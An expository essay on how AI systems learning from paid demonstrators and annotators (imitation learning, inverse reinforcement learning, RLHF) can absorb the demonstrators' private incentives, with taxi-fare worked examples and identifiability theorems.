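# Learning values from demonstrators whose incentives diverge from the intended beneficiary

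## How machines learn from paid people, and where incentives enter

Many machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from people. Engineers record how drivers or office workers do a task and train a model to do the same, or they hire people to write sample answers for a chatbot and judge which of two answers is better. Most of these people work for money. Their pay, the effort a task takes and their hopes of keeping the job can give them interests that differ from those of the system's eventual users, and the data they produce then reflect self-interest as well as knowledge of the task. The problem involves both machine learning, which has methods for inferring goals from behaviour, and economics, which has a long-established theory of people who act on other people's behalf.

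A taxi passenger wants to get from the airport to Manhattan quickly and cheaply, but a driver paid by the meter earns more on a longer route. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) measured this temptation by comparing metered airport trips with flat-fare ones. Suppose a navigation company pays to put a GPS logger in the cab and trains a route planner on the traces. When the experienced driver turns onto the expressway, the trace doesn't show whether the turn was meant to avoid a traffic jam or to add a few dollars to the fare.

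The driver in this story is the demonstrator, the person whose actions, answers or judgements train the system. The navigation company is the principal, the party that commissions the demonstrations and pays for them. The beneficiary is the later traveller whom the planner ought to serve. A firm that trains a tool for its own use is principal and beneficiary at once, but often the two differ, and then the principal writes the contract while the beneficiary lives with the result. Anything that makes an action worth more or less to the demonstrator than to the beneficiary is a private incentive. In other words:

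worth to demonstrator = worth to beneficiary + private incentive

The demonstrator acts on the left-hand side. The planner needs the first term on the right.

### Copying, inferring and comparing

The simplest way to learn from people is imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce what demonstrators do by predicting the action a person took in each situation. For language models, this is called supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write the answers they thought a good assistant would give, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Imitation learning doesn't require a theory of what the demonstrator wants, and the model learns to copy any detours in the data along with everything else.

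Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour, then has the system act on it. A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions by how good they are for someone, so it can also guide the system on roads that no driver in the data took. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that scores every action zero, and a later proof makes this precise.

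Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among them, and they happened to learn from taxi drivers. They described each path through Pittsburgh by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate, miles of slow road and number of hard left turns, and took the reward of a path to be a weighted sum of those counts. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the drivers' average counts. Ziebart and colleagues picked the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the averages require. It has a compact form:

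P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the paths considered, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's expected counts equal the counts in the data.

The data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Yellow Cab drivers over twelve weeks. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely path shared 79% of its distance, on average, with the path the driver took, against 72% for a rule that picks the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance "and other factors", but did not name the fare. Nothing in the data suggests that these drivers padded their fares, but if some did, the model could only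 have represented that motive as a preference for certain roads.

They wanted the learned function both for predicting where drivers would go and for recommending routes. Including the drivers' lucrative detours makes the model better at predicting which way a cab will turn, but worse at giving directions. If the traveller's own reward is also a weighted sum of those 22 counts, matching the counts guarantees that a planner that samples its routes from the fitted distribution serves the traveller exactly as well as the drivers served their passengers, detours included. A planner that always takes the top-scoring path has no such guarantee, and can recommend a frequent detour every time.

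Some tasks are easy to judge and hard to demonstrate. For these there is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to people's comparisons and trains a system to score well on it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which was better. The average answer took three to five seconds. They converted the answers into rewards with a formula that Bradley and Terry had published in 1952 and that resembles the rating system for chess players:

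P(A preferred to B) = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

If people choose A over B 80% of the time, the formula sets the reward of A above that of B by the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a usable reward function. For OpenAI's language model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so one annotator's habits enter the reward model many times.

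RLHF has since become one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book whose current version dates from November 2026, reports that text from stronger models has largely replaced human-written answers as material for imitation. But the leading laboratories still guard the preference data they collect from human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and "professional workforces" produce the data for the most popular models. An annotator, a demonstrator paid to label, compare, write or rewrite training examples, therefore still has some influence over how these systems behave.

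### The assumption underneath

The resemblance between the two exponential formulas is no accident. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations, comparisons and even a hand on the off switch all fit one pattern, in which a person picks an option from some set with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

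The set of options contains two items in a comparison, but in a demonstration it contains every path the person could have taken, which the learner has to guess. The number β measures how rational the person is. At zero the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. The reward in the formula is the *intended* reward, the one people want the machine to pursue. IRL and RLHF thus usually assume that behaviour reflects, with some noise, the values to be learned. Plain imitation does not formally require this assumption, but anyone who deploys the resulting copy to serve a beneficiary relies on it.

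Suppose the direct road is worth 0 to the passenger and the detour −1, but the driver has a private incentive to take the detour, an extra fare worth 2. The driver then values the detour at +1 and, by the formula with β equal to 1, takes it 73% of the time, compared with 27% without the extra fare. A learner that assumes these choices reflect the passenger's values infers that the detour is one unit better than the direct road, when it is actually one unit worse for the passenger.

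Adjusting β to treat a driver who takes odd roads as noisy does not solve the problem. Noise can explain why people sometimes miss the better option, but not why they mostly choose the worse one. For any positive β, the option people choose most often comes out as the best. Assuming a noisier driver makes the error larger, because with β at one half the same trips imply an advantage of two units for the detour.

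### People who act for others

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. They argued that if both parties pursue their own interests, there is good reason to think the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. This divergence creates three costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the "residual loss" from whatever divergence remains. Training a machine on the agent's conduct changes the scale of the residual loss. For example, a route planner that has learned a driver's detour, which cost one passenger a few dollars, repeats it for every traveller who asks for that route.

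Jensen and Meckling also pointed out that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, and the supply of training data has several levels. A laboratory typically buys comparisons from a vendor, which hires the annotators. Lambert describes data companies repeatedly failing to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action. The vendor's incentives and the annotators' are separate problems, and a contract that fixes one may not fix the other.

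Incentives can diverge from an employer's goals without anyone meaning harm. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updated from a 1975 article) collected cases in which organisations paid for the conduct they hoped to prevent. A large insurance company measured how accurately its clerks paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Patients complained when they were paid too little but seldom objected when they were paid too much, so new clerks soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" A model trained on those claims files would learn to overpay, and it would score well on the company's measure of accuracy. Kerr did not think that formal rewards explain everything. Some employees care about doing the job well whatever the scheme pays for, but Kerr observed that their employer benefits from this by luck, not because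 of its reward scheme.

### How cooperative IRL set the problem aside

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, borrowed this theory early, with the machine as the agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts cooperative inverse reinforcement learning among the methods that rest on the economic framework. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. They cited Kerr as well as Jensen and Meckling, but argued that while the agents in economic models have desires of their own, misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because a designer who could write down the right reward function could program it in.

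Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a workshop example to show what the shared reward makes possible. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human can make two items, and the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that the human prefers paperclips and, if it had no initial leaning either way, makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. Had the human made one of each, giving up 0.04 in value, the robot could have inferred that the human was nearly indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore teaches better by choosing an action that would be slightly worse in isolation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that plain expert behaviour is in general a suboptimal way to teach.

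All this depends on whose reward the human is teaching. If the human in the workshop is an employee who earns a commission on paperclips, they can choose demonstrations that teach the robot to increase that commission. In the 2016 game, the human is the principal and, in effect, also the beneficiary, whereas the taxi driver the robot learns from is an agent working on someone else's behalf.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper on whether a machine will let people switch it off, has the same gap. It proves that a robot uncertain about a rational human's preferences never loses by waiting for her decision, since she stops it only when stopping is better for her. The paper models human error only as random slips that become rarer as the stakes rise. This does not cover an operator whose bonus depends on keeping the machine running. Her decision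 to leave it on would reflect her own interests and be poor evidence about those of the people the machine affects. The same problem applies to RLHF, because Christiano and colleagues described their method as an instance of the cooperative game in which the human's only move is to state a preference.

Ignoring private incentives was a reasonable simplification for a theory of one person and one household robot, but it fits much less well when the demonstrator works under contract. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves suggested extending the game to groups of people with competing objectives.

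### Four kinds of private incentive

Pay can directly reward the wrong action. Kerr reports that Broward County, Florida, paid court-appointed psychiatrists $325 if they judged an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 if they judged the person competent, for the same examination. Of 598 incapacity proceedings begun and completed in the county in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. That figure alone does not prove the fee decided the verdicts, since most people who reach such a hearing may really be incapacitated, and Kerr gives no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee. But a model trained on the verdicts would learn whatever effect the fee had. Incentives of this kind push judgments consistently toward the better-paid answer.

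Incentives can also diverge over effort, because careful work is tiring and careless work pays the same where nobody checks. Economists call care that the principal cannot see "hidden effort" and the resulting problem "moral hazard". In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to annotators who compare chatbot answers, and warned that without monitoring, human nature will lead them to "random effort-saving annotations". In their model, an annotator treats some share of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If 80% of careful readers prefer answer A and the annotator is careful half the time, A wins 65% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts its advantage at 0.62 instead of the 1.39 that careful work would have given. Coin flips weaken the signal without reversing it, and more data can make up for them. An annotator who saves time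 by always picking the longer answer does more harm, because those choices teach the system that length is good.

In this model, the company is the principal and the annotator is the agent, so principal-agent theory is again applied to people. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) starts from the same pairing and the observation that nothing guarantees that paid annotators will produce good data.

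Other demonstrators are strategic. They care about what the system will do once it has learned, so they choose demonstrations or labels to change the result. Liu and colleagues contrast their coin-flippers with the annotators in a model by Hao and Duan, who misreport their preferences to shift the combined result toward their own interests. A strategic annotator may work very carefully. The distortion also depends on how the learner uses the data. An annotator who knows that the company averages everyone's scores has a reason to exaggerate, while one who doesn't know how the scores are used has much less to gain.

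Finally, a demonstrator may fear that the system will take over the job. The working paper *Labor as Capital* reports an online survey experiment in which some participants were told that employers might use surveillance data to train AI models. Those participants said they would be less willing to document their work and more likely to evade monitoring. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. If the fear does change behavior, the change may be hard to detect in the data, because the most valuable parts of the job are missing.

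One person can have several of these motives at once. An annotator who is paid per item and expects to lose the work next year has reason both to hurry and to hold back, and the labels alone may not show which motive affected them.

### Error, lack of skill and the boundary with self-interest

People also mislead machines when they have nothing to gain. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their contractors had not written most of the prompts and could misread what a customer wanted. Honest errors can also be systematic. Lambert notes that raters tend to let the opening words of an answer decide the comparison, and that they favor answers that agree with the user. A learner may pick up these biases as readily as those that come from incentives.

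Changing the reward can help distinguish a private incentive from an error. Under a flat fare, a driver who takes detours for profit should stop, while a driver who does not know the shortcut will keep missing it. The test is less clear when effort is involved. Liu and colleagues name exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes of bad labels that involve no bad intention, but an annotator may be exhausted because the pay per item is low, in which case better pay would also reduce the errors.

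Instructions can also lead contractors to reward answers that serve the beneficiary poorly. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the trained model hedged too much, even on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction partly caused this. If so, the beneficiary got worse answers even though the contractors did what the principal asked, without making a mistake or pursuing their own interests.

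The same paper says directly whose preferences its model had absorbed: those of the contractors, the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who sent the prompts. It adds that customers may not have their own users' well-being at heart, since a platform may want a model that keeps people online for as long as possible. It also notes that the contractors formed their preferences while doing "a paid job". To see whether the results held beyond the people who produced the training data, the researchers recruited a second group of contractors, who preferred the new model to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. That is good evidence that the model had not merely picked up the quirks of 40 individuals, but it is little evidence about incentives, because the second group came from the same vendors and was also paid. Lambert's book still lists as an open question whether professional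 annotators follow their instructions or "their innate values".

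## When behaviour cannot show whose interests it serves

Lambert's question looks like one that enough data would settle. Data on behaviour alone will not settle it, and the reason is simple arithmetic. In symbols, the demonstrator's reward function r_D is the beneficiary's, r_B, plus the private incentive p:

r_D = r_B + p

Now take any function h of the situation and the action, add it to the first part and subtract it from the second:

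r_D = (r_B + h) + (p − h)

The demonstrator makes the same choices under any split between r_B and p that gives the same sum. A detour worth +1 to the driver may be worth −1 to the passenger and bring in an extra fare worth 2, as in the earlier example. It may also be worth +1 to a passenger who likes the river view and bring in no extra fare. Without some outside knowledge of r_B or p, the split is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it.

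### Recovering the demonstrator's own reward

A learner can't start on the split until it has r_D, and even that is hard to recover. Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation, or state. Their condition is that, in every state, switching to another action for one step and then going back to the policy must not bring in more reward in the long run. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as a set of inequalities:

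(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every action a

R lists the reward of each state. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, a number below one, shrinks future reward at each step. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from following the policy from each starting state. If R is zero everywhere, every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, so any set of GPS traces is consistent with a driver who cares about nothing.

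Amin and Singh separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the harmful part. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant is harmless because it changes only the units, like converting dollars to cents. The ambiguity is harmful when two rewards differ but the demonstrator never faced a choice that would tell them apart. For example, if a driver never comes near a toll bridge, a learner can't find out what the driver thinks of tolls.

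Noisy behaviour is more informative, because the frequencies show how strong a preference is as well as its direction. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied demonstrators who choose by the exponential rule from the previous section and look ahead to later rewards. They proved that the reward functions that fit such a demonstrator are exactly these:

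reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, λ is the amount of noise, and v is any function of the state. With n states and k actions, the reward function has n × k numbers. The frequencies in each state add up to one, so behaviour determines only n × (k − 1) of them and leaves n free. Behaviour therefore doesn't settle how reward is divided between now and later. For example, a driver who turns into a slow street may like the street, or may expect a good fare at the end of it.

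If a choice has no later consequences, γ is zero and the learner can determine the reward up to a constant in each state, which does not affect the choice. A taxi trip fits this case if we treat each complete route as a single option. The learner can then recover the driver's reward for every route, up to that constant, but still cannot tell how much of that reward the passenger shares.

### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

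These results rest on an assumption about how a reward function leads to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described a person by a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The learner sees only the policy. They showed that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is one line long, because a planner may ignore the reward function and output the observed policy.

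This is a no-free-lunch theorem, meaning that without assumptions, no method of inference beats any other. If a machine acts on its guess, then whatever it does, some candidate reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible. Researchers usually avoid such worst cases by preferring simple explanations, but most of the paper is about why that fails here.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Any planner and reward function that fit the person already contain the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. A few more lines of code can turn the policy into an absurd explanation, such as a zero reward with a planner that ignores rewards, or a reward function that gives a point for whatever the person happened to do. These explanations are therefore about as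 short as any that fit. A preference for simplicity also can't separate a person's values from their negation, because putting a minus sign in front of both the true reward and the true planner adds almost no code. The resulting explanation describes someone who wants the opposite of what the person wants and always fails to get it.

The argument holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, because one could design a language in which the true explanation happens to be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, but their support for this is qualitative. A full account of a human being would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. The result about negation does not depend on this conjecture.

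The paper is about irrationality, but its argument also applies to private incentives, even when the demonstrator is perfectly rational. Adding the two parts of the true pair (r_B, p) gives (r_D, 0), a demonstrator with no private incentive. This pair is at most slightly longer than the true one and often shorter. The pair (0, r_D), a demonstrator who cares nothing for the beneficiary, is just as short. The pair (−r_B, p + 2r_B) is at most a few symbols longer than the true one and has the same sum, but it reverses everything the beneficiary wants. An engineer who asks for the simplest split will probably get the one with no private incentive, which is the assumption that led the learner to recommend the taxi detour.

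A learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions": beliefs about the reward function or the planner that nobody can derive from observation alone. They compare the gap to Hume's point that one can't deduce what ought to be from what is. They don't regard the situation as hopeless, because people often agree when they judge each other's motives, so people must share such assumptions. One example is "Passengers do not want to pay more for the same trip". A learner would rely heavily on this assumption but could not derive it from any quantity of GPS traces.

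### When the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

An engineer's model of the demonstrator will be wrong somewhere. Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how much such errors matter in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between the true and learned reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite.

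One of their theorems shows that, for the standard noisy models, the error stays below a chosen limit exactly when the real demonstrator behaves like the modelled one with a slightly altered reward function. A private incentive alters the reward function, so the theorem applies to it. If the model is otherwise right, the learner recovers r_B + p, and its error is the distance between r_B + p and r_B. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a formula for how large the alteration may be. To keep the error to 0.1, p can be at most about a fifth of the size of r_B, ignoring any parts that do not affect how policies rank. An extra fare of fixed size will therefore push the error over the limit wherever the passenger has little at stake. Only the order matters in a choice between two roads, so a fare that reverses the order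 produces an error of 1.

Other mistakes can cause large errors even when they are small. In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate required the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. By that standard, the exponential model is robust to a wrong value of β but to no other error, and a model of the demonstrator as perfectly optimal is not robust to any error. A wrong discount factor is especially harmful because, however close the assumed value is to the real one, some reward functions lead to an error of about half the scale or more.

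The problem arises because some rewards have no effect on behaviour. Suppose a driver's reward function includes a bonus for entering the expressway and a penalty for leaving it, set so that the two cancel under the driver's own discount factor. The driver behaves as if neither existed. Under a slightly different discount factor they do not quite cancel, and because the bonus can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh everything else in the learned reward. A contractor who expects to leave in three months may well discount the future differently from what the engineers assumed, so a private incentive can affect the learned reward through the discount factor as well as through pay.

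Small errors in the observed frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. A driver with β equal to 1 takes the direct road 50.025% of the time if it is better by 0.001, and 49.975% of the time if it is worse by 0.001. Skalse and Abate proved that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward can rule out such reversals.

Skalse and Abate conclude that inferring preferences in this way calls for caution, which seems right, but their measure is strict. It divides out the size of the reward, so mixing up two roads that are almost equally good counts as the maximum error even though the traveller would hardly notice. The result on discounting also relies on reward functions with very large hidden credits. They suggest that limiting the candidate rewards could avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward is still among them. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues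 in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors that shrank as the models improved.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for handling human error assume that the person's policy stays fixed. But a driver in the first month on the job is still learning which detours earn more money, so the driver's policy is likely to change.

### A worked example with invented numbers

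In this invented example, a meter pays the driver $2.50 a mile, and a possible detour adds 2 miles and no time. On metered trips the driver takes the detour with probability 0.73. With β equal to 1, the difference in reward between the detour and the direct road is the natural log of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27), or about +1. A learner that describes routes only by their length divides this difference by the 2 extra miles and infers that each mile is worth +0.5. Its planner will lengthen a trip whenever doing so adds no time.

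Suppose the engineers suspect the fare and add the driver's pay to the model. The detour brings 2 more miles and 5 more dollars, so the two weights must satisfy

2 × (value of a mile) + 5 × (value of a dollar) = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns, so different pairs of values satisfy it. A driver who loves distance could value a mile at +0.5 and a dollar at 0. A driver who cares only about money could value a mile at 0 and a dollar at 0.2. A driver who hates driving but needs the income could value a mile at −2 and a dollar at 1. All three take the detour 73% of the time.

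No amount of metered data can separate the effect of pay from the effect of distance, because pay on every metered trip is exactly 2.5 dollars per mile. Ten thousand trips would fix the log-odds to within about 0.04 but leave the split between the two effects as uncertain as before. Detours of other lengths don't help either, because a 4-mile detour brings 10 dollars and gives the same equation multiplied by two.

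Now add trips at a flat fare, where extra miles earn nothing. On these trips the driver takes the detour with probability 0.18, a log-odds of about −1.5, so a mile is worth −0.75. Putting that into the equation for metered trips gives

2 × (−0.75) + 5 × (value of a dollar) = 1

and a dollar is worth 0.5. This driver dislikes distance, and an extra mile costs them as much as losing $1.50 would. The learner that saw only metered trips had the sign wrong.

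Observing trips at a higher meter rate would separate pay from distance just as well as observing them at a flat fare. If the rate rose to $3.00, the same weights would predict a log-odds of +1.5 and a detour on 82% of trips. Either comparison requires pay per mile to change while everything else stays the same. New York's flat-fare airport trips come close to this, as a later section shows, but in any real comparison the drivers, passengers or roads may also differ. If drivers who dislike long routes pick up more of the flat-fare trips, the learner will attribute to pay a difference that comes from the drivers.

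The calculation also assumes that the driver chooses with the same care under both fares. Suppose β falls to one half on flat-fare trips because less money depends on the route. The same 18% then implies that a mile is worth −1.5 and a dollar 0.8, which changes the size of both estimates but not their signs.

### What is left after removing the pay

Once the two weights are known, the pay term can be deleted, but this removes only part of the driver's private incentive. The planner now assigns each mile a value of −0.75 instead of +0.5 and recommends the direct road, which is a clear improvement. But −0.75 is the *driver's* dislike of distance, which may include fuel, wear on the car and boredom, and perhaps some concern for the passenger. The rest of the private incentive is therefore still mixed with the traveller's interests.

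Each of the four rows in the following table divides the value of the 2-mile detour differently. Every row adds up to +1 with the extra fare and −1.5 without it, so all four fit both sets of trips perfectly.

| Worth to the traveller | Extra fare | Driver's other private reasons | Total on metered trips | Total on flat-fare trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +2.5 | 0 | +1 | −1.5 |
| −1 | +2.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
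| 0 | +2.5 | −1.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| +1 | +2.5 | −2.5 | +1 | −1.5 |

The repaired planner assumes the first row. The second row matches the earlier example. In the third, the traveller cares only about time and is indifferent. In the last, the traveller enjoys the ride and would be better off with the detour.

The planner can sometimes give good advice even when the engineers cannot tell which row is true. The direct road is better for the traveller in every split where the driver's other private costs are less than 1.5 units. At 0.5 units per dollar, that is $3 for the whole detour. If the engineers know that two miles of fuel and wear cost less than $3, and can think of no other private reason to avoid the detour, they can recommend the direct road with some confidence. The $3 bound settles only this choice, because it does not determine how much the traveller dislikes distance. A planner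 needs that value to weigh two extra miles against three minutes saved.

To go further, the engineers need evidence about the travellers from another source. They could ask travellers, or record people who drive themselves and pay for their own fuel, although those people may not resemble the travellers who will use the planner. Without such evidence, the engineers have to assume that drivers and travellers dislike distance equally, and they should state that assumption.

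### More environments and more demonstrators

Much of the theory of identifiability since 2016 is about removing ambiguity by observing people in more than one setting. Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments. The learner can then recover the reward function, up to units, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically with the required precision. Cao and colleagues proved that two noisy demonstrators can be enough if they have different discount factors or face sufficiently different environments. Each demonstrator alone leaves the function v undetermined, but a reward that fits both has to satisfy two sets of equations, which usually determine it up to a constant.

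*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether two demonstrators' behaviour identifies the reward function. The test stacks the equations for both demonstrators into one matrix. With n states there are 2n unknown values, and the reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent equations. The test needs accurate transition probabilities, because small errors in them can change the rank.

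Rolland and colleagues also found a case in which no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the true reward function. It arises when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. A driver can't stop the rain, so adding a penalty for rain to the reward function changes no decision, and a learner can't detect the penalty. This ambiguity often does no harm. They give conditions under which a reward function that fits two demonstrators still produces the best behaviour in a third environment, even though it is not the true one.

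All of these theorems assume that the demonstrators share one reward function. For taxi drivers, that function is r_B + p. Drivers in Pittsburgh and Boston who work under the same meter rate drive on different roads but have the same pay rule, so recording both groups at best helps the learner identify the sum more exactly. Rolland and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for rewards built from a list of features, which requires that no feature be a fixed combination of the others. Distance and metered pay don't meet that condition in any city with a single rate per mile, because metered pay is then a fixed multiple of distance.

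Annotation projects have the same problem. Hiring another hundred annotators through the same vendor at the same rate per item adds people but no variation in pay. Averaging their labels would cancel the effects of private incentives that varied randomly between annotators, but a common pay scheme pushes everyone the same way.

If the demonstrators work under different pay rules, they no longer share a reward function, and the theorems no longer apply as they stand. Cao and colleagues note that a reward function consistent with both demonstrators may not exist. If engineers found none, they would know that something other than the roads differs between the drivers. Finding one would not show that the drivers' incentives match the intended beneficiary's interests, because a single reward function can also fit drivers who all face the same temptation.

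### Varying the pay on purpose

The closest formal match to the fare problem comes from Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They divide a person's reward function into a fixed part, which the learner doesn't know, and a part that belongs to the task, which it does:

total reward = θ + R

Their examples of θ are concerns that a person brings to every task, such as health or courtesy on the road. R might be a reward for parking the car. They show that nobody can identify θ from one task. But a learner that can choose R can find θ by binary search. It offers a reward for staying in a state, sees whether the person stays or leaves, and raises or lowers the next offer. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for all states at once. If each component of θ lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate it to within 0.01.

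In the taxi example, R is the fare and θ is everything else the driver cares about, measured in dollars. A perfectly consistent driver would take the detour at $2.00 a mile and refuse it at $1.00, and the search would close in on $1.50. The noisy driver takes it on half the trips at $1.50. A learner that can't set the fares is much worse off. When someone else chooses the tasks, Amin and colleagues can limit the number of serious mistakes the learner makes but can't guarantee that it finds θ, because the fare may be the same every time.

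Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, studied a principal who sets the payments. In each round the principal offers a sum for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total of payment and private reward. The principal never sees the private rewards but can learn the differences between them by making random offers. The offers have to span the whole range of the agent's rewards, so that the right payment could make any action the agent's top choice. A small change in pay therefore reveals little. In the taxi example, raising the meter from $2.50 to $2.60 moves the detour rate only from 73% to 75%, and a change in the weather could hide that difference. By Dogan and colleagues' bound, halving the remaining error takes roughly four times as many random offers.

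Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, proved that the estimates also converge when the agent is still learning its own rewards, provided that it does not choose wrongly too often. In both papers the principal wants to influence the agent, for example by paying patients to take their medicine, so the agent's own reward is the right thing to estimate. An engineer who wants to serve a third person can learn from the same experiment how the demonstrator responds to money and what else the demonstrator cares about, but still has to work out how far the beneficiary shares those other concerns.

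An agent can also gain by acting consistently on false values, as a numerical example from Dogan and colleagues shows. Three actions are worth 0, 4 and 3 to the agent, and 1, 8 and 2 to the principal. Both prefer the second action, so the principal doesn't need to pay for it and the agent receives 4. Now suppose the agent behaves from the start as if the third action were worth 9.5. The principal has to pay 5.5 to get the second action, which still leaves it with 2.5, more than the 2 it would get from the third. The agent's total rises to 9.5. Because the agent's choices fit the false values perfectly, the principal's estimates converge on those values. Dogan and colleagues point out that an agent needs detailed knowledge of the principal's rewards and strategy to extract the most money this way, and that agents seldom have it.

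## Demonstrators who try to steer what the system learns

The agent in Dogan and colleagues' example acted as if it had different values to get a larger payment. Demonstrators can have a reason to misrepresent their values even without payment, because what they show now affects what the trained system does later. A driver who lives on a busy street could avoid that street on every recorded trip so that the route planner learns to send traffic elsewhere. The identifiability results above don't cover this driver, because they assume that people choose according to how much they like each action, and this driver's choice also depends on how the planner learns.

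### Several people and one robot

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extended the 2016 cooperative game to a robot that serves several people. Each person has a private reward function, and the robot's objective is the sum of these functions. The people are both demonstrators and beneficiaries, because they show the robot what they like and are then affected by what it does. Each person cares only about their own reward function, so they may gain by misleading the robot about it.

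Suppose the robot pools everyone's demonstrations and fits a reward function with the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues used on taxi drivers. This method matches the average feature counts in the data, so each demonstration affects the result only through those averages.

Three neighbours share a gardening robot, for example, and each shows it how many minutes to water the lawn. Two of them want 2 minutes and show 2. The third wants 5. If the third neighbour is honest, the robot learns

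(2 + 2 + 5) / 3 = 3

The third neighbour can do better by working backwards from the result. For the average to be 5, the three numbers must add up to 15, and the other two contribute 4, so the third must show 11:

(2 + 2 + 11) / 3 = 5

The robot now does exactly what the third neighbour wants, because of a demonstration that nobody wants it to copy. If the garden tap runs for at most 8 minutes, the third neighbour can still move the average to 4. Without that limit, the other two can respond by showing 0 minutes. The third then has to show 15 to get the same result, and none of the demonstrations matches what any neighbour wants.

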